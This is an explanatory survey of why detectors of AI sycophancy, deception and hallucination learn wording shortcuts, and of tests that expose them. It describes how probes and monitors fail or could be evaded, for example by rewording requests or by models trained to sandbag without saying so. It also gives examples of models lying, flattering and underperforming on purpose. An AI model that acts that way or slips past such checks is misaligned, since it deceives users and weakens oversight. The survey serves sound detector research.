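# Lexical shortcuts in classifiers that detect sycophancy, deception or hallucination

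## What is a lexical shortcut, and why does a detector learn one?

Developers of large language models use *detectors*, which are classifiers that score a model's output or internal state for sycophancy, deception or hallucination. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the model's own best judgement doesn't support it. *Deception* is causing a false belief by saying something the model internally represents as false or misleading, and a *lie* is deception in which the statement itself is false. *Hallucination* is presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, regardless of intent.

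Developers train many detectors on examples of text that show a behaviour and examples that do not. Training finds whatever distinguishes the two sets, which may be the behaviour itself or wording that happened to accompany it, such as praise in the sycophantic examples or theatrical vocabulary in the deceptive ones. A *surface feature* is a property of wording or form (a stock phrase, tone, length, formatting) that can change while the behaviour stays the same. A *lexical shortcut* is a detector's reliance on a surface feature that accompanied the behaviour in its training data but does not constitute it. A detector with such a shortcut can do very well on test examples that resemble its training data, yet flag polite, honest replies and miss sycophancy that is dry and unflattering.

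### What the wording leaves open

Whether a text is sycophantic, deceptive or hallucinated depends on how it relates to something outside the text. For example, a user might suggest that a bug is on line 12, and the model might reply, "Yes, the bug is on line 12." This reply is sycophantic if the model would have picked line 30 without the suggestion, but plain agreement if it would have picked line 12 anyway.

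*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for sycophancy with three conditions: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a view of themselves), the reply moves toward that cue, and the move weakens the reply's grounding, scrutiny, independence or completeness. Warmth, empathy and agreement do not meet the third condition by themselves. The rule's standard is good epistemic practice, whereas the definition above uses the model's own judgement, so the two can give different results when a model is sincerely wrong. A labeller who sees only the reply does not have enough information to apply either one.

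For deception, the missing piece is what the model represents as true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have no accurate information and simply produce a plausible sentence, which is hallucination. It may have mixed or negative evidence and go along with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement; that is sycophancy, and a lie as well if the model represents the claim as false. Or it may pursue an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The output is identical in every case. (Shi and colleagues call all of these deception, since they define the word by its effect on the recipient. The narrower sense above also requires that the model represent the claim as false or misleading.)

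Researchers differ on what counts as the model's view. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, sample five answers to each question under an ordinary helpful-assistant instruction and keep the questions that the model answers correctly. They count any contradiction of that default answer as a lie, even when the model is told to play a flat-earther, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) instead uses test sets that label false statements from an "alien" or "medieval peasant" persona as honest, because the falsehood comes from the character and nobody is manipulating anyone. A detector that flags a medieval character's false medical claim would therefore be scored as correct on the first dataset and wrong on the second.

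Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on something outside the text, either the truth or a source that should support the statement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives instructions for one such check. Under these instructions, a claim is a hallucination if it explicitly contradicts a reference answer, contradicts itself, or gets a specific verifiable detail wrong, such as a name or a date. A correct detail that the reference lacks does not count, and neither does an answer that is wrong but vague. A reader could check only for self-contradiction from the text alone, since a made-up date, for example, looks like any other date.

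A detector can still work from text if it has already learned the fact that the text leaves out. For example, a language model that has learned the date of a treaty can catch a wrong one. But ordinary training does not force a detector to compare the text with what it has learned when the wording already predicts the label.

### Detectors and how developers score them

A *text-based detector* takes only the written conversation as input. It may be a fine-tuned classifier, which is an existing language model that a developer has trained further on labelled examples to output a score. Or it may be a *judge*, a language model that is given a text to grade and grading instructions like the ones just described.

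A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) take the vector *h* at the network's middle layer, at the last token of the reply's content. They compute a weighted sum *w·h + b* and map it to a number between 0 and 1. Developers often try several kinds of detector on one problem. For example, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares probes with prompted models and with a fine-tuned model.

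A score becomes a decision only once somebody picks a threshold. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is then the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it flags. In *Did you lie?* (2026) the threshold sits where a lie-detection probe flags 1% of ordinary completions. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are bad, and it depends on how common the behaviour is. With a base rate π,

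precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

*AUROC*, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses it as its main measure partly because class balance does not affect it. This makes AUROC useful for comparing datasets, but it can be very misleading about how a detector will perform in use. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes has an AUROC of 0.996, yet with the threshold low enough to catch every lie in the test data, it also flags 10.3% of the honest responses. At that threshold, if one reply in twenty were a lie, about two in three flags would be false.

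### One phrase, in training and in use

In an invented example, a developer collects 500 sycophantic replies and 500 honest ones. The phrase "absolutely right" occurs in 400 of the sycophantic replies and 50 of the honest ones. A detector that only checks for the phrase classifies 400 sycophantic and 450 honest replies correctly, which is 85% accuracy.

The developer then runs the detector on 10,000 replies from a newer model, 500 of which are sycophantic. The newer model's sycophancy is mostly accepting bad premises without objection, so the phrase appears in only 30% of the sycophantic replies. It appears in 40% of the honest ones, because users are often right and the model tells them so.

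| | Training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies with the phrase | 400 of 500 (80%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Honest replies with the phrase | 50 of 500 (10%) | 3,800 of 9,500 (40%) |
| Base rate of sycophancy | 50% | 5% |
| Precision | 400/450, about 89% | 150/3,950, about 3.8% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Precision has fallen below the base rate. A reviewer who picked replies at random would find more sycophancy than one who followed the flags. (For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the true and false positive rates, which gives 0.45 here.)

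Sycophancy became rarer, which alone would have cut precision from 89% to about 30%, because the original rates of 80% and 10% would produce 400 true flags and 950 false ones. AUROC would have stayed at 0.85. The rest of the drop in precision, and all of the drop in AUROC, came from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. In this case, the phrase went from being more common in sycophantic responses to being more common in non-sycophantic ones.

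### Why training picks up the phrase

Training adjusts a detector to minimize its average error on the examples. On the invented data, a detector with no features can do no better than answer "50%" every time, which gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.693. If it can use only the phrase, its best answers are 89% when the phrase is present and 18% when it is absent, and the average loss drops to 0.418. The phrase alone removes about two fifths of the loss, even though the calculation doesn't involve the concept of sycophancy.

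Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as a general property of discriminative training, which picks any feature that separates the classes in the training data. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Testing on a random held-out part of the same data would not have exposed the problem, because those scans carry the same tokens.

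*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and formally defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it adds none. The invented phrase is worse than this definition requires, because in deployment it suggests the wrong label.

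A detector could learn both the phrase and the behaviour, but there is some reason to expect it to rely mainly on the phrase. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) recounts the common explanation, that large models favour simple patterns and spurious features are often simpler, but adds that it remains unclear what makes a feature easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this explanation for a case where "simpler" has a clear meaning. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The true label is −x₁x₂, so it is positive exactly when the first two entries differ, and neither entry predicts the label on its own. A third entry, x₃, equals the label in nearly all the training examples.

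A lie has the same structure. If x₁ encodes the model's answer to a yes-or-no question and x₂ encodes the answer it represents as true, the reply is a lie exactly when the two differ. The third entry corresponds to the giveaway phrase.

In their proof, a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent learns x₃ first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so the training signal weakens and learning of the relation between x₁ and x₂ stays suppressed. After training on enough data to have learned the relation if there were no shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. The theorem requires these exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the inputs grow longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a fixed share of exceptions,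 the network eventually learns the relation too, though it does not forget the shortcut. A detector built on a pretrained language model starts with far richer features than this toy network, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why detectors learn shortcuts than for predicting how any particular detector will behave.

When a shortcut matches the label in every training example, the data cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended target. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained on them to find "the truth" gets exactly the same supervision as one trained to find "the prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and more ally trials would not remove it.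 On rival trials the two targets are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is one minus its AUROC for the truth. The same problem arises with wording if every sycophantic example opens with praise and no honest one does, because the labels for "sycophantic" and "opens with praise" are then identical.

### How datasets come to contain giveaways

Few datasets are as bad as that by accident, but the cheap ways of making one all push in this direction.

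The most obvious way to create a lexical shortcut is to have one generator write all the positive cases. HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, contains pairs of answers generated with ChatGPT, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it with a plain comparison of the texts. Changing the generator may not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers which had learned the giveaways in one language model's data did much better on other models' data than on human data, which suggests that text from different models shares some of the same giveaways.

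Instructions to lie can also create shortcuts. Spontaneous lies are hard to collect, so researchers tell a model to deceive and use that instruction to label its answers, as in the instructed half of *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026). Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in several training sets for lie-detection probes, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) predicts the label, and is sometimes the only difference between honest and deceptive examples. Their own data had the same problem at first, because every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the default prompt. They made a second version that puts both answers under the same persona prompt.

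Hollinsworth and colleagues paired truthful and deceptive replies to the same scenario and measured how often their detector scored the deceptive one higher. It did so nearly always when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but only about half the time, or little better, when the model had deceived without being told to. Switching the detector's training set to *on-policy data*, text produced by the model under study, did not fix this. Part of the reason is probably that the detector had learned traces of the instruction. But the sample of spontaneous deception was small, and some of the "deceptive" replies printed in the paper disclose the fact the model was supposed to be hiding, so low scores for those replies may be correct.

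Detectors also make the opposite error. In the stress tests in *Position*, existing deception probes often flagged sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only", and models that were only translating or rehearsing a deceptive line.

A detector can also learn a shortcut from wording that recurs across its prompts. Writing hundreds of different prompts is tedious, so researchers reuse a few templates or have one model write them all. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 57 pairs of system prompts, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most contrasting honesty with dishonesty, though 34 of the pairs vary the framing to test whether the prompt's surface form affects the probe. Reuse also makes the usual test less reliable. Jayabahu warns that a random split of the game's trials may put the same prompt configuration in both the training and test sets, so a good test score does not show that a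 probe will work on a new template.

Earlier work on natural language inference showed that a dataset's wording can reveal its labels. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large benchmark. It labelled 67% correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels, and they often used "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction, added a purpose for a neutral sentence, and replaced "dog" with "animal" for an entailment. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and beat the most-common-label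 guess on six. Gururangan and colleagues noted that these patterns are hard to remove, since deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that negation words were still the strongest clue to contradiction in SNLI.

### Artifacts and real correlates

Some giveaways exist only because of how a dataset was produced. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) describes an extreme case from a related task, telling machine-written text from human text. In one collection of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the machine texts were clean blocks of text. Checking for a double space identifies human authorship in that collection with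 99% accuracy. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a classifier on collections of this kind, and its macro-F₁ (which averages performance over the two classes) was at least 0.995 on further abstracts from the same source. On four benchmarks without the formatting difference it scored 0.333, the same as a classifier that gives one answer to everything.

Other surface features do correlate with the behaviour. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length statistics often match or beat much more elaborate detectors. A judge supplied the labels, so some of the correlation could come from how the judge treated long answers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a classifier uses 27 properties of the citation text, such as the length of the title or the presence of "et al.", to detect fabricated references. Part of what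 it learns is specific to individual models. When the test citations came from a model absent from its training data, its score dropped by 0.135 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.091 for GPT-5-nano, the two largest drops among ten models.

It is sensible to use a real correlate. Someone with 10,000 answers to check and time for only 200 could reasonably start with the long ones. But a correlate is evidence only while conditions hold, and a new model, a different group of users or a developer's effort to shorten answers can weaken or reverse the correlation. Training a model against the detector's score is a more targeted change of the same kind.

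Researchers disagree about which word-label correlations are a problem. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, so all such correlations are spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues in response that they are inevitable in large training sets and to some extent even desirable. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) offers the criterion that seems the most useful for detectors, which is that a correlation is a problem when the word predicts the label but changing the word doesn't change the label. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of restaurant reviews. Replacing "pizza" with another food usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not, so only the correlation with "pizza"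 is a problem. Identifying such words requires knowledge of the task, because word frequencies alone can't distinguish them.

By that criterion, length and double spaces are both shortcuts. Padding a true answer does not make it false, and deleting "absolutely right" from a reply that endorses a user's mistake leaves the reply sycophantic. An artifact stops being useful as soon as the text comes from a different source, while a real correlate may stay useful for years. The phrase in the invented example is an artifact if the 500 sycophantic replies came from a model told to gush, and a correlate if they came from real conversations, but the counts of 400 and 50 would be the same in both cases.

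## How can one test whether a detector reads wording or behaviour?

Testing whether a detector has learned the behaviour or a lexical shortcut requires examples on which the two would give different results, or at least a measure of how well a detector could perform using wording alone.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran five such tests on one kind of detector in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes detect harmful user requests, such as "How to make a bomb", so the numbers do not carry over to sycophancy, deception or hallucination, but the reasoning behind the tests does. They took the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last layer and the last token of the request. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes, to separate one dataset of harmful requests from one of ordinary requests. On a held-out fifth of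 the same data, accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset.

### Transfer to new datasets

For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from one of two other datasets. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the requests in Dolly, which are all harmless, but only 0% to 43% of those in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are all harmful.

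Even a detector that doesn't rely on a shortcut can fail on a new dataset if that dataset is harder or was labelled by a different rule. Neither explanation is likely here, because three of the same models, asked directly whether a request was malicious, were correct on at least 96.5% of the requests in each of the four datasets tried, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

A misplaced threshold is harder to rule out. A probe could score every AdvBench request above every Dolly request and still put both sets below its threshold. Its AUROC would then be 1 and its accuracy on AdvBench would be 0%. A developer could repair that probe with a few labelled examples from the new source, but the accuracies do not distinguish it from a probe that can no longer rank the requests at all.

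Successful transfer to another dataset is weak evidence that a detector reads behaviour, because both datasets may share the same telltale wording. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent often transfer almost perfectly between datasets, yet their performance collapses when the most predictive words are removed.

The probe also has to stay fixed during the test. Jayabahu gave one model 14 variants of a system prompt in the secret-bit game and measured how well probes recovered the truth on the deceptive trials. A single frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across the variants, while probes retrained for each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials. Most of the retrained probes' variation therefore came from the retraining, not from some prompts making the model hide the truth.

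### Word-count baselines

A *word-count baseline* is a simple classifier whose only input is word or phrase frequencies. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word or short phrase as if they were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%, on the same kind of held-out data on which the probes scored 98%. They took this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

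However, a perfect detector of harmful intent would also score close to 1.00 on these datasets, and the naive Bayes result would be the same. The baseline shows that wording is enough to score well on this data, so a high score is no evidence that a probe has learned anything beyond wording. Finding out what the probe uses requires changing the wording and measuring how its score changes.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, reply to Wang and colleagues with a control for probes that detect a safety classifier's errors. Companies often run a ready-made safety classifier over each request and reply, and its verdicts sometimes contradict the company's own policy. Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the classifier's internal state to estimate when a verdict contradicts the policy, and they reversed the verdicts that probably did. As a control, they ran the same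 procedure using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29.1% to 80.6% of the unsafe items that the classifier had let through, and the text version caught 6.6% to 55.8%. In every combination, the probes caught at least 21.6 percentage points more than the text version.

So a detector can get much more from internal states than from word counts. This doesn't contradict the naive Bayes result, since the safety classifier has probably already caught the items with the most obvious wording, and Sandoval and Topcu did not repeat the test on harmful requests. Their text baseline could also have been stronger, since it used only short strings and they left its regularisation (the penalty that limits overfitting) at a default value. They note that the probe recovers no new information about the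 input. The classifier computes its internal state from the same text, so a better text model might close part of the gap.

### Crediting a probe only with what it adds

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, turns the comparison into a rule:

added value = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the strongest text baseline.

Kazei put 784 factual questions to small language models and probed their activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. Four baselines made the same predictions without the activations. One used the question's word frequencies, one used numeric features of its text, and the other two added its subject area and then its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe added 3 points or less when predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the variation between test folds. The gain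 was larger when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, at 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, again within the variation between folds.

Small margins are especially suspect because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers for the probe with the best of only four baselines. Even a probe that captured no information beyond the baselines would score slightly higher on average.

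The rule also depends on which text the baseline gets. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into output tokens, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The probe outperformed a baseline built on the question's wording because it predicted the wording of the reply. A baseline given the reply's first word would probably have removed most of that advantage.

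A small gain over a word-based baseline does not prove that a probe relies on wording. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a baseline using weighted word frequencies separated sycophantic replies from others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97. The probes' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on a Llama model. Even a probe that detected sycophancy perfectly could not have added much more on the Gemma data, because the baseline was already close to the maximum.

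A high added value may only mean that the baseline was weak. The toxicity baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) rose from 0.836 to 0.904 when its training set grew from 500 examples to about 5,000. In the same paper, activations beat word frequencies by 13 points on sentiment. That lead is easier to explain, because counting the words in "not bad" does not show that the phrase is praise.

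### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two examples that differ in behaviour but share almost all their wording, or the reverse. Suppose two models give the same reply, agreeing with a user that the bug is on line 12, but only one of them would have picked that line unprompted. A text-based detector must give both replies the same score, so it can't distinguish them, but a probe might, because it reads the model's activations.

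The harm in a harmful request is in its text, so making the request harmless means changing some of the words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in each harmful request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful.

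This is much better evidence than the naive Bayes result, since it shows that the probes often flag requests that have no harmful content. It is less clear what triggers them. The prompt asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so many of the cleaned requests are probably odd sentences, unlike anything in the harmless training data. Wang and colleagues report no check that the cleaned requests were sensible or even harmless, although they could have asked the models directly, as they did with the original requests.

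The cleaned requests also appear to include near-copies of the probes' training examples. One of the datasets, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 requests, so a held-out fifth could give only multiples of 5%, but the reported results include 11%, 17% and 37%. A probe that had partly memorised "How to make a bomb" as harmful might flag "How to make a bread" for that reason alone. So the rates of 63% to 92% are a poor guide to how often such a probe would flag ordinary requests. On Dolly, the rates were 5% to 21%.

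*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses a tighter design to test whether a model represents what a user wants from it. Both requests in a pair end in exactly the same text, and the probe reads the activations there, so any difference must come from what the model has carried forward from the earlier words. The probe is tested on phrasings absent from training, and a word-count baseline is tested on the same split. In the first version, requests for an evaluation contained an explicit instruction such as "be blunt" and the requests paired with them did not, so the probe might have detected only that an instruction was present. A further version gave both requests an instruction and varied its content, and the probe still worked.

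### Paraphrase

Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the behaviour, so a detector of the behaviour should give roughly the same score before and after. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, compared with 21% to 37% before paraphrasing. The table gives these results as the share of requests flagged.

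| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all | Not reported |
| Harmless content | 64% to 79% | 0% to 17% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on "instructional patterns", meaning the phrasing and format of the harmful requests. Phrasing clearly matters, but the results don't cover paraphrased harmful requests, the case a developer would most want to know about. Similar probes missed most unfamiliar harmful requests in the transfer tests, so these probes might also miss paraphrased ones, and anyone could then evade them by rewording a request. If the probes still flagged paraphrased harmful requests, their main fault would be false alarms.

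The paraphrases differ from the cleaned requests in two other ways. GPT-4o had instructions to make them flow naturally, which would have smoothed out some of the odd sentences, and the paraphrases are no longer near-copies of training examples. Either change could account for part of the recovery.

Paraphrasing a reply to test a detector of sycophancy, deception or hallucination can also change the reply's correct label. If the paraphrase adds "possibly" to a made-up date, the reply no longer presents the date as fact, and a paraphrase that tones down excessive praise may remove the sycophancy along with the wording.

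### Innocent examples with suspicious wording

A more direct test for false alarms uses harmless examples that contain alarming words. The XSTest benchmark has many such questions, including "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe questions, though they give no breakdown by model or training set.

A rate like that shows that alarming words can outweigh a harmless meaning. It does not show how often the detector would be wrong in use, because the benchmark's questions are deliberately difficult. It also does not measure how the detector handles harmful requests in bland language, which need a separate test.

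Inserting a word into an otherwise unchanged text isolates the word's effect better than collecting new texts does. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) used this method to test models trained to reject malicious instructions. Adding a single token that is common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of the prompt also raised its rejection rate, from below 10% to as much as 90%.

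Some probes hold up fairly well against misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries written with misleading surface cues. Each query's cues were meant to disguise a particular property. The probes judged that property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text baselines. This shows that reliance on wording isn't inevitable, although the probes weren't trained to detect sycophancy, deception or hallucination.

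### Deleting the most predictive words

Researchers can also remove the words that best predict the label and measure how much the detector's performance drops. In *The Illusion of Intent*, this reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its cue would drop to about 0.5, whereas an AUROC below 0.10 means that it ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time. The remaining text must have shifted the probes' scores in the wrong direction, perhaps because the words left in the malicious prompts were ones the probes associated with harmless prompts. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on the deleted words, but the size of the drop also reflects how the deletion affected the rest of the text.

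Deletion tests are also hard to interpret when the deleted text is good evidence. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. If a model writes that it will answer wrongly on purpose, that sentence is valid evidence of sandbagging, and a probe should use it. The drop does show that the probes depend on such text, so they may work less well when a model leaves it out.

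To check this without deleting anything, the researchers trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. The AUROC fell from 0.89 on unfiltered text to 0.51 for sandbagging, and from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias. Gaps left by deletion cannot explain the low scores because these texts are intact, but the extra training may have changed the models' activations in other ways.

### Contrasts in which the behaviour is absent

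The tests so far include the behaviour in at least some of the examples. A control contrast uses two groups of examples that both lack the behaviour but differ in the suspected cue. If the detector still separates the groups, it must be responding to something other than the behaviour.

Jayabahu ran a control of this kind on probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. The replies inserted after the instructions did not state the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the two kinds of instruction.

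Ordinary test data would not reveal that a detector recognises only the instruction. Suppose that half the trials carry an honest instruction, under which the model lies at rate *a*, and half carry a deceptive one, under which it lies at rate *b*. A detector that labelled every trial with a deceptive instruction a lie, and every other trial honest, would be right for a fraction ½[(1 − *a*) + *b*] of trials. With *a* = 5% and *b* = 90%, that is 92.5%.

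A control contrast cannot show that a detector ignores the behaviour, since the detector may respond to both wording and behaviour. Passing a contrast rules out only the giveaway it tests, which is a reason to run several. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* includes seven pairs of prompts for non-deceptive behaviours. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets that each set truth against a different suspected giveaway, and every earlier probe failed on at least one.

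### Finding shortcuts that nobody has listed

Most of these tests require the researcher to guess the shortcut first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the guessing and then checks whether the classifier uses each candidate shortcut.

A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether a sentence contains "never". The program then runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

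A pattern that predicts the label in the data may still play no role in the classifier. UNMASK therefore looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and asks whether the classifier leans towards the label that the pattern suggests. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern and preserves the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning has survived. The measure is the change in the classifier's probability for the suggested label:

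Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut in use if Δp is negative on average, large enough to matter and statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained for natural language inference. Of ten patterns that predicted labels in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. This is direct evidence for the gap in the naive Bayes argument, since it shows that wording can predict the label very well without the classifier relying on it.

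Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether a model relied on shortcuts when classifying two sets of film reviews. It did not use any of the 13 patterns that the program could test as a shortcut. These patterns were sentiment words, which are part of what the task measures, and removing one while preserving the sentiment barely changed the prediction. The check covered one model with one random seed.

The edits are better controlled than plain deletion, but in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not preserve the correct label. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so Δp is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. The method misses anything that is hard to write as a true-or-false rule, including topic and style. For a sycophancy detector, it could test the phrase "absolutely right" or the length of a reply much more easily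 than a generally warm tone.

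## Do sycophancy detectors recognise sycophancy, or only praise and agreement?

The crudest sycophancy detector is a list of words. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used one in *Old Habits Die Hard* to study whether a model that has been sycophantic once in a conversation is likely to be sycophantic again. In each conversation, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether the model agrees. In one dataset the user claims expertise but gives a wrong answer, and in the other the user claims to be usually wrong but gives the right one.

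Their program searches each reply for agreement words (such as "yes", "correct" and "right") and disagreement words (such as "not", "n't", "no" and "wrong"). When the user is wrong, a reply counts as sycophantic if it contains an agreement word and no disagreement word. When the user is right, any reply that doesn't fit this pattern counts as sycophantic, presumably because the model is then going along with the user's self-doubt.

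"Yes, that's right" therefore counts as sycophantic in only one of the two datasets. The words show only whether the model agreed, and the researchers already knew whether the user was right. In ordinary conversations, where nobody has checked the user's claims, the same lists would detect only agreement.

They don't detect agreement very reliably either. In one conversation the user insists that Epsilon comes between Kappa and Mu, and the model answers that the letter "right after Kappa" is Lambda. The answer corrects the user, but the rule classifies it as sycophantic because it contains "right" and no disagreement word.

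The program could also make the opposite error and pass a sycophantic reply as honest. Suppose a user wrongly says that the Tropic of Capricorn meets Africa's Atlantic coast in Angola, when it does so in Namibia. If the program matches parts of words, as the entry "n't" suggests, it would count "Yes, as you know, it's Angola" as disagreement because "know" contains "no". "Then you should book a flight to Angola" would also pass as honest, because it accepts the mistake without using any agreement word.

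Simhi and colleagues checked 900 labels by hand and found 6.5% wrong on average. Models gave sycophantic replies to wrong answers only about 13% of the time. At these rates, 1,000 replies to wrong answers would include about 130 labelled sycophantic and 65 labelled incorrectly. If all the errors were false alarms, half of the sycophantic labels would be wrong. The 6.5% also covers labels for hallucination and refusal, so the error rate for sycophancy alone could be higher or lower.

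### Agreement and praise, warranted or not

A better word list would fix some of these errors, but it would still confuse warranted agreement or praise with the unwarranted kind. The arithmetic examples below come from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), and the praise examples follow *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026).

| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
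|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The user says that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model agrees. | The user says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees although it knows better. |
| Praise | A five-year-old solves an easy problem, and the model says "Great job". | An engineer solves an easy problem, and the model says "Great work!" |

Only the cases in the right column are sycophantic. As with the bug on line 12, the reply alone is not enough to tell which column a case belongs in, and for praise it also matters who the user is. A detector that has learned to recognise only agreement and praise will flag the cases in the left column too.

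Agreement and praise also occur separately. A model can call a user brilliant and then correct them, or it can endorse a false claim in a flat tone, which misleads the user more.

### Telling sycophantic from genuine agreement

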